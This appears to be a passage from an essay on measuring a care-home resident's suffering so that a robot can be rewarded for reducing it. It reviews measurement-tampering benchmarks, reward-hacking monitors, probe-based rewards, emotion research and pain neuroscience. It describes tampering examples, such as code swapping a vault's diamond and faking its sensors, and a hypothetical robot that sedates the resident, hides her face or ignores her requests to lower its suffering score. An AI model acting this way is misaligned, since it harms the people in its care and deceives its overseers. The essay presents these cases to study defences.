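| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a vault, simulated in Python code | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Three probing methods beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
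| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Two probing methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes 5 to 10 test cases | The baselines did better than the new methods |

In one fake positive from the vault, the code removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness, and overwrites the functions that report shine and contents. The simple baselines were to train a whole model on the trusted data alone, or on the measurements in all the data, and use its scores to try to separate real positives from fake ones.

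The probing methods start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements. The most direct one trains a probe on the trusted data and applies it to the rest. On the stories this went badly wrong, and the probe tended to rank fake positives above real ones. Three others use the untrusted data more cleverly:

- Probing for evidence of tampering looks for cases where the measurements disagree, since something has probably interfered with one of them, and trains a probe to recognise similar activations elsewhere.
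- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes will look the least like trusted cases.
- Concept erasure removes the direction that predicts "all measurements are positive" and then trains a probe on the trusted data, in the hope that it will have to rely on the true outcome.

A fifth method leaves out some untrusted cases when training the model itself to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. It was one of the four methods that worked on the vault, but it did poorly on the stories. Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently. They write in their discussion that no method came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in their summary that four did.

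For the resident, evidence of tampering might be a calm face on a night of broken sleep. A probe could learn from such contradictions if the robot sometimes hid only one sign, but a sedative that suppressed every sign from the first dose would leave none. Similarly, Roger and colleagues regard the text and program datasets as less realistic because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in them. They also wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no AI system had learned to do it.

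### What came after the benchmarks

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a model to learn several concepts that fit the same labels but disagree on new cases. This method suits a probe for suffering, since designers could look at the evenings on which two candidate concepts disagree and decide which is right.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the Alignment Research Center's idea of flagging when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They then trained detectors only on easy questions with correct answers, and tested whether the detectors could flag use of the faulty rule on hard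 questions.

An earlier version of this test used only two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising whether the prompt mentioned Alice. When the researchers used 16 names of each kind, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. The best detector, which could also learn from unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 with one model and 0.79 with another. On tasks other than arithmetic, many detectors for the second model performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may help when little is at stake but are not yet good enough for higher stakes.

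Work from 2026 has moved towards systems that actually exploit their rewards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat in an agent's environment, so that a program can check whether the agent took them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on the activations of models whose training data contained either no reward-hacking examples or only reward-hacking examples, then tests it on models whose training data contained between 5% and 90%. *hacktrace* (2026) applies a similar detector while a model is writing code.

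All of these tests depend on someone knowing the true outcome because they wrote the code, assigned the names or planted the opportunity. A probe for pain can't be tested this way, because nobody can create a known amount of pain in a resident.

### Reading the reward from a frozen model

A probe can also supply the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used probes this way to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false statements in long answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to label statements as true or false, and the team trained four probes to predict those labels.

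The process has three steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the policy reviews it separately and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how legible and relevant the reply is.

Prasad and colleagues reported 58% fewer false statements than the original model made. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from training, which made the model's ordinary answers more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves.

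The full 58% reduction also required generating 32 replies to each suspect claim and using the probes to pick the best. With the same detector and inserted corrections but no training, the original model achieved a reduction of around 31%. So this is good evidence that the probes contain useful information, but weaker evidence about what rewarding a policy with them achieves. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not get its 10 points by saying less.

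Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 with Gemini, the grader they imitated. When the researchers picked the best of 256 replies from Gemma using its own ratings from 1 to 10, the result was nearly 15 percentage points worse than when they used the probes.

During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the policy had written. To see why this matters, let x be the text, θ the policy's current weights and θ₀ the original ones. The reward could be either of these:

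p(h(x; θ)), from the policy's own activations

p(h(x; θ₀)), from the frozen copy's activations

Training changes θ, so if the probe read the policy's own activations, the same text could score higher after training because the network had come to represent it differently. When the probe reads the frozen copy instead, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy has to write something else to raise its reward. Policies can also learn to satisfy a probe without changing the behaviour it is supposed to measure, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might produce this even with a frozen copy.

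To check for damage, they also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's activations. The replies selected this way were of almost the same quality as those selected using the frozen copy. A remaining weakness is that the same grader labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, although people audited samples of its work.

Freezing would protect a care robot's reward much as Everitt and colleagues' rule of scoring every plan with the current model does. The robot could no longer earn reward by changing how its network represents a grimace, but it could still change whether the camera records one. In Goodfire's experiment, a wrong date stays wrong however the policy phrases it, and a web search can expose the error. But the care robot's x consists of observations that the robot helps to produce, so a frozen probe is still open to input tampering.

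A frozen model cannot learn about tricks that emerge during training, so it would keep treating the calm they produce as ordinary calm.

### Withholding reward from padded reasoning

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a frozen probe to take reward away. Some language models write out their reasoning before answering and often continue long after the answer is settled. To find that point, they cut the reasoning off after each step and told the model to answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct answer as padding.

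They trained a probe to recognise padding from the original model's activations. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of that model processed each attempt. If the probe's average score was above a threshold, the attempt received no reward, even when the answer was correct.

With this filter, the probe flagged 7.6% of programming answers, compared with 26.7% after the same training without it. In a test of tool use, the share fell less, from 53% to 47%. The reductions of 100% and 50% on two other tests are less impressive than they sound, because the number of flagged answers fell only from 3 in 500 to none and from 8 to 4. Penalising length instead made the programming answers shorter but more padded, with 37.4% flagged.

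Because the probe had shaped the training, its score could have fallen only because the policy had learned to fool it. Parekh and Goyal therefore made new labels by cutting off the reasoning again, and checked whether the original probe still ranked padded programming answers above the others. Its AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. This test may be easier than it looks, because the probe only had to rank whole answers. It was trained on labels for individual steps, and had scored 0.928 on those.

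Two outside checks also found less padding in the filtered answers. A language model that did not see the probe's scores judged 73% of the filtered programming answers free of padding, compared with 49% of the unfiltered ones. When a judge compared answers in pairs, it found the unfiltered answer more padded 71% of the time in mathematics, but only 57% of the time in programming. The filter may also have made the model worse at programming. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 18.3% of the programming problems and the unfiltered one 21.4%, though each condition had only one training run.

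This audit worked because the researchers could produce correct new labels whenever they needed them. Designers of a suffering probe would have to produce such labels for the evenings the trained robot brings about, which are the hardest for a nurse to label.

### What language models represent about a user's feelings

Language models are the best-studied networks that might represent a person's distress. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions from short stories that Claude wrote about characters with a given emotion. The directions respond to meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great because Tylenol took away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the dose in the message rises from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction increases.

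That result shows a gap between the emotion the user expresses and what the network represents, but the user isn't hiding distress and may feel exactly as good as the message suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as an assessment of the situation, so a probe that designers took for a measure of the user's fear would here be measuring danger.

The researchers also looked for a representation specific to the user. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Both sets worked equally well for the user, the assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The directions also followed the emotion most relevant to the current words rather than a person's lasting state.

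Where designers take the reading therefore matters. Activations just before the assistant's reply predict the reply's emotional tone (r = 0.87) better than activations at the end of the user's message do (r = 0.59). A reward based on activations just before the reply could favour a cheerful chatbot regardless of how the user felt.

One experiment came close to separating felt from expressed emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which characters showed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They trained a single probe to pick the character's emotion from 15 options, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

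| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Character shows the emotion | 71% |
| Character hides it | 76% |
| Character discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Character writes a story | 76% |
| Character discusses other people | 83% |

On these figures, the probe detects hidden emotion as well as open emotion. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, they found little emotional content in the highest-scoring passages, and they suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data. Each dialogue also came after a description of the characters' emotional states, and this description defined what they felt, as with the emotion score in RLVER. The probe may therefore not have had to infer a feeling from guarded behaviour.

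The same study found a direction for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. This direction might be useful as a warning sign, but it marks a mismatch between a situation and a person's behaviour, and some people in such situations really are calm.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), which tested models' answers rather than their internals, reports that every model it tested recognised hidden emotions less well than apparent ones. In Chinese, GPT-5's score fell from 66.9 on apparent emotions to 57.6 on hidden ones, and Claude's fell from 67.0 to 48.2. In English, no model scored above 38.3 on hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled this as hurt,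 but the intended answer was dislike.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) takes its labels from the writers themselves. It masks the emotion words in texts where people described their own feelings, and asks 14 language models to fill them in. These labels are closer to felt emotion than an outsider's judgement, but they cover only feelings that the writers chose to disclose. None of these studies trained a probe on data from people who hid their distress at the time and reported it later, which is the comparison needed to separate felt emotion from expressed emotion.

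## Checking a measure against suffering itself

Nobody can observe the resident's suffering directly, the way they could open the vault and look for the diamond. Even on an easy evening, a nurse labels her comfortable based on what she says or how she behaves. If a probe matches 95% of such labels, that figure measures its agreement with judgements based on reports and behaviour. Where the probe and a label disagree, either may be wrong.

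This matters because studies of faces, brain scans and neurological patients have found many cases in which suffering occurs without its usual signs, or the signs occur without suffering.

### Faces that mislead

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on whether people can infer anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from facial movements. A scowl is a good sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people rarely scowl for other reasons (specificity). People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but expressions vary a great deal across cultures, situations and people in the same situation, and people often scowl for reasons unrelated to emotion.

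Barrett and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.20 to 0.39 between a face and an emotion as weak evidence of reliability. Even at 0.39, the emotion accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the face. They add that studies almost never address validity, which would require independent evidence that a person who looks angry is in fact angry.

Deliberate expressions vary too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had a moderately reliable and specific facial expression.

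*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports more favourable results. It analysed how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average expression in response to a video predicted the average feeling very accurately. But individuals varied widely, which matters for a care robot because it has to judge one face at a time.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) tested two estimators on 20 people aged 22 to 90, none with a known cognitive impairment. Each person had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot and afterwards reported what they had felt. One estimator classified their facial expressions, and the other used a language model to analyse their words.

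The face classifier detected disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, although people mostly reported happiness, calm or attention. When the reported emotion was one the classifier could recognise, it was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. People tended to keep a serious, concentrated face while talking to the machine. The language model had more emotions to choose from and was right 45% of the time. Its typical mistake was to treat fear or sadness in a story about the past as the speaker's present feeling.

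The sample is small. The test compares two kinds of sign with a report, so it can't show how often the reports were wrong.

### A brain measure that follows heat pain

Researchers have tried to get closer to the experience by scanning the brain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) ran four experiments with 114 healthy people, using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In the first, 20 people rated heat on their forearms. A machine-learning program found a weighted pattern of activity, or "neurologic signature", that predicted these ratings. For people whose data the program had not used, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.74.

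The researchers then applied the signature to three new groups:

- In 33 people who felt a range of temperatures, it recognised 93% of painful conditions and 93% of painless ones.
- Another 40 people had recently gone through a painful breakup. When the researchers compared two scans of the same person, the signature was stronger for painful heat than for a picture of the ex-partner 95% of the time.
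- The last 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid. At the drug's peak, the signature's response to painful heat had fallen by 53%, whether or not they knew they were getting it.

These are good results for a measure of pain, but the program learned from people's ratings, so the signature still relies on self-report as its standard. The signature also doesn't measure suffering in general. In the breakup experiment, people felt worse when they saw a picture of an ex-partner than when they saw one of a friend, and the difference was about as large as that between painful heat and warmth. Yet the signature identified the ex-partner's picture only 56% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

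Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, scanned 60 people and found different neural patterns for the two experiences. A measure of suffering would therefore have to combine several patterns.

Placebo treatment provides another test of the signature, because it lowers reported pain while the heat stays the same. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) put the same cream on two patches of skin and told people it was a painkiller on one patch and an ordinary cream on the other. During a training session they secretly used less heat on the "painkiller" patch, so that people learned to expect relief. They then scanned 392 people while applying equal heat to both patches.

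Participants reported less pain on the "painkiller" patch, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), but the signature hardly differed (d = 0.04). The data favoured no effect on the signature by odds of 23 to 1. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) had found a similar gap in pooled data on 603 people from 20 studies, with an effect of 0.66 on reported pain and 0.08 on the signature.

The placebo may have changed only how people rated their pain, or it may have made them feel less pain because their brains judged the same signal to be less threatening, which the signature would not detect. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues favour the latter kind of explanation. They also used a second signature, trained to predict the variation in pain ratings that the heat and the original signature left unexplained, and it did fall with the placebo. But because it was also trained on ratings, it may partly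 reflect how people choose a number.

*Nature exposure induces analgesic effects by acting on nociception-related neural processing* (2025) found almost the opposite pattern. Exposure to nature lowered reported pain and the original signature, but had much less effect on the processes the second signature covers. An estimator built on either signature alone would therefore miss one of these kinds of relief.

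### Pain activity without pain, and pain without distress

Overall activity in a set of brain regions called the pain matrix is a coarser measure. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, tested it on two people who have never felt pain because a genetic mutation disables part of the nerves that would carry the signal. The researchers pressed a fine point against the back of each person's hand 24 times and did the same to four other people of similar age.

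Both groups rated the sensation about equally strong, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The four controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the other two people felt none but still had significant activity in pain-matrix regions. The difference in activity between the groups was not significant, but with only six people the researchers could have missed a large difference. They also measured activity across whole regions, so the result is not direct evidence against the finer pattern in Wager and colleagues' signature.

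These regions may respond to anything that grabs attention. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* (2012) reports that painful and painless stimuli activated similar regions, largely in proportion to how noticeable they were. The parietal operculum may be an exception, since *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (2019) reports that it responds to heat pain in particular.

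The question matters most for patients who can't respond. *Can they Feel?* cites a study of 30 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as unconscious. Painful electrical stimulation of a finger activated brain regions linked to the unpleasantness of pain in nine of them. Given the result from people born without pain, this activity does not prove that the nine patients felt anything, but they may have felt something despite not responding.

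In a condition called pain asymbolia, people seem to feel pain without minding it. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients who developed it after damage to one side of the brain. They hardly flinched at pinpricks or painful heat, and some laughed. In three patients, the researchers also measured the levels at which an electric shock began to hurt and became unbearable. The shock began to hurt at 5.1 milliamps on average, not far above the 3.9 for five healthy people. But the patients' endurance, which depends on the difference between the two levels, was more than 600% greater.

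Philosophers disagree about what these patients feel. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, point out that many people with the condition also have trouble understanding language. In an early case, a patient agreed that a pinprick hurt but didn't know what the feeling was, and wondered whether her heart was hurting. Two other patients remembered someone inflicting pain on them but reported that they had not felt it.

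In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some patients had no language problem and still described their experience as pain. They add that people who have just had morphine often report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. If they are right, a patient's "yes, it hurts" can be true while the patient isn't suffering.

The opposite also occurs. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved as if in pain during seizures but reported no pain.

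A brain measure could also miss suffering because it covers the wrong regions. Many researchers had linked the unpleasantness of pain to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes Roger, a man who had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala to a viral infection. He put a hand in ice water four times and each time rated the pain or its unpleasantness at or near the maximum. He withdrew his hand after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. An estimator that relied on those three regions would have had almost nothing to measure in Roger.

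### Measuring something that nobody can observe

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its scores match a network of predictions. A theory of suffering might predict that a suffering score rises after a hip fracture, falls after an opioid dose, correlates with poor sleep and has little correlation with talkativeness. Each correct prediction supports both the score and the theory.

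A failure is harder to interpret, because the score, the theory or the experiment could be at fault. When the placebo left the signature unchanged, the signature may have missed part of pain, placebos may change pain ratings but not pain itself, or the heat may have been too mild to cause much pain to relieve.

If several measures have only one cause in common, their correlations with one another reveal how closely each follows that cause. Let x be a nurse's rating, y a sleep record and z the resident's own later report. Suppose that each reflects her suffering plus an error of its own, and that the errors are independent. If ρₓ is the correlation between the nurse's rating and suffering, then

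ρₓ² = (r_xy × r_xz) / r_yz,

where r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and so on. With correlations of 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42, the nurse's rating correlates with suffering at 0.80, although nobody has observed the suffering.

The calculation goes wrong if two measures share an error. Suppose a sedative both relaxes the resident's face and keeps her still in bed, so that the nurse's rating and the sleep record are wrong on the same nights. If this raises r_xy to 0.72, the formula gives 0.98 for the nurse's accuracy, which is too high because some of the agreement between the two measures comes from their shared errors.

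Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, calls a deeper version of this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), he explains that people who measured temperature by the height of a liquid in a tube relied on a law connecting the two. To test that law, they had to compare heights with temperatures, but they could not find the temperatures without already trusting some thermometer.

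Scientists made progress in measuring temperature anyway. They started from the feeling of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. Later they trusted the instruments where the two conflicted, as when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he changed the density of the air. This meant that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though it didn't prove that the air thermometers were.

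Designers could similarly build several estimators of one type and reject the type if the estimators contradict one another. Temperature was an easier case, though, because physicists eventually had a theory of what thermometers measure, and nothing Regnault measured was rewarded for lowering the reading.

A score can also pass these checks and still leave something out. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron examine how psychologists validate well-being questionnaires. They accept weighing many kinds of evidence together, but object that, in practice, researchers rely on a narrow range of correlations and avoid the question of what well-being is.

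For example, a questionnaire that asked only about the resident's hip might correlate as expected with her medication, sleep and mobility but miss her fear at night. Correlations can't show whether fear should count. Researchers have some reason to avoid deciding what should count, since philosophers disagree about well-being and a scale based on one theory may not convince supporters of another. But even if a questionnaire states no theory, someone still has to choose what it asks.

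### An anchor that the robot can move

Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt applied these ideas to a trained system in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). They wanted Twitter to recommend posts that users valued, not just ones they clicked on. Their model treats value as a latent variable that influences several behaviours. It needs an anchor, a behaviour that the designers are confident they can interpret. They used requests to see similar posts less often, because someone who makes that request almost certainly didn't value the post. The anchor helps in estimating how other behaviours relate to value.

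A simplified version for the care robot shows how this works. Let the anchor A be a request for pain relief, S the state in which the resident is suffering, and B some pattern of other signs. Suppose she asks for relief on 30% of the evenings when she is suffering and never when she isn't. Suppose also that, given her state, asking is independent of the other signs. Then

P(S | B) = P(A | B) / 0.3.

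If she asks for relief on 24% of restless evenings and 3% of quiet ones, the chance that she is suffering is 0.8 on a restless evening and 0.1 on a quiet one. The designers have learned how strongly restlessness indicates suffering without labelling any evening as "suffering".

They still need the 30% figure, and they can't count how often she suffers without asking. The anchor reduces Chang's problem to one assumption but doesn't remove it.

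A robot that can influence the anchor can make this assumption false. Suppose the robot ignores her requests on restless evenings until she mostly gives up, and she goes from making them on 24% of those evenings to 6%. If the designers refit the model, it will estimate the chance of suffering on a restless evening at 0.2, though she suffers as much as before. The robot has changed what the model infers from her restlessness without hiding the restlessness itself. Twitter could have caused a similar error by moving the option to a menu that few people open.

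Keeping the old model would preserve the meaning of restlessness, but a request would still raise the estimate to 1, so the robot would gain by preventing requests. A better anchor would be the resident's answer to a nurse who visits at random times while the robot is elsewhere. Balogh's report-trained learner lacked this kind of independent source. The designers would also have to recheck the 30% after each round of training, because a resident who has learned that asking is useless may not tell the nurse either.

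### What a variable for suffering should do

Suppose the designers have found a variable in the robot's model that might represent suffering. The evidence so far suggests three requirements:

- It should fall when suffering falls, whatever brought the relief. Each brain signature followed some kinds of relief and missed others.
- It should stay the same when someone changes only the signs, for instance by relaxing the resident's face.
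- It should agree with what she later tells someone who has not seen the estimate and whom the robot cannot influence.

The table shows how suffering and three rival variables would respond to four changes.

| Change | Suffering | Bodily pain | Visible distress | Suffering she will report tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opioid eases the pain in her hip | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Her daughter's visit eases her fear | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
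| A drug relaxes her face but leaves the pain | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| A drug stops her remembering the evening | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |

Testing with an opioid can't distinguish the four variables from one another, so a designer who tested only painkillers might accept any of them. Each of the other changes distinguishes one rival variable from suffering. The last row also shows why agreement with later reports is not enough, because a robot rewarded for good reports tomorrow could get them by making her forget.

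To fill in the column for suffering, the designers have to know what each change does to suffering, which is what they are trying to measure. As with temperature, they can start where people's own judgement is fairly good. Volunteers could put a hand in ice water, with and without a painkiller or a drug that relaxes the face, and describe how it feels at the time and again the next day. Patients with painful hips but no dementia would be closer to the resident's case. If the variable behaved correctly for all these people, the designers would have some reason to trust it for her, but they would still be assuming that dementia does not change how the robot's model represents suffering.

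Showing that a variable stays the same takes more evidence than showing that it changes. If each person serves as their own comparison, about 30 people give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, but detecting a shift of 0.15 standard deviations requires about 350. The placebo study was large enough to make a very small effect on the signature unlikely. A test with six people could easily fail to detect a change in a variable that the robot can shift by a large amount.

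The tests also need to include the ways the robot itself learns to change the measure. A variable may stay the same when an engineer covers the camera, yet fall when the robot's arm hides the resident's face. Designers would have to watch what the robot does after training, reproduce its new habits with people who can speak, and test the variable again. Each added test rules out some of the other things the variable could be tracking, but no list of tests rules out all of them. For example, a variable that combined pain and fear could pass every test in the table and still miss grief.

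### The case for asking the person

All of these checks depend at some point on what people report. There is a good argument for making self-report the standard, because only the person has access to the experience. If a scan suggests that someone is comfortable but she insists that she is in pain, the main reason to trust the scan is that it has matched other people's reports.

Reports can also reflect more than a physical measure does. *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome May Challenge the Interruption of Artificial Nutrition and Hydration* cites the view that even a weak stimulus can cause great suffering in someone who believes it is ominous and will never end. It also quotes a well-known definition of pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is". That is a useful rule for a nurse who might otherwise dismiss a complaint, but as a definition it implies that a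 person who can't report pain has none, which the International Association for the Study of Pain rejects.

A more defensible rule is to believe a report unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The wording of the question can be such a reason. In the early case of asymbolia, the examiners asked "Did that hurt?", which invited the patient to use a word she may not have understood. Politeness can be another reason, since someone given a supposed painkiller may say it helped just to be polite.

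Memory is another reason to compare the variable with the earliest report that the robot can't influence. Roger has severe amnesia, so the researchers repeated their instructions every 30 seconds. He gave clear ratings while his hand was in the water, but his account the next day would have been unreliable. The resident may also forget, so a nurse who asks "Does it hurt now?" could get a true answer that the resident couldn't give the next morning.

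That influence may be hard to exclude. A robot that spends all day with the resident could teach her to answer "fine", and she might then say the same to a nurse. To check, a nursing home could randomly assign some residents to the robot. If they reported less pain than the other residents but slept just as badly and flinched just as often when someone moved them, the designers would have reason to doubt the reports.

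When the variable and the resident's report conflict, the safer response is to act on whichever one indicates pain. If she reports pain and the variable is low, staff should believe her, because an unnecessary examination usually does less harm than untreated pain. If she reports no pain and the variable is high, a nurse should still look for a cause. If a resident can no longer answer, trust in the variable has to be based on how well it worked for people who could.
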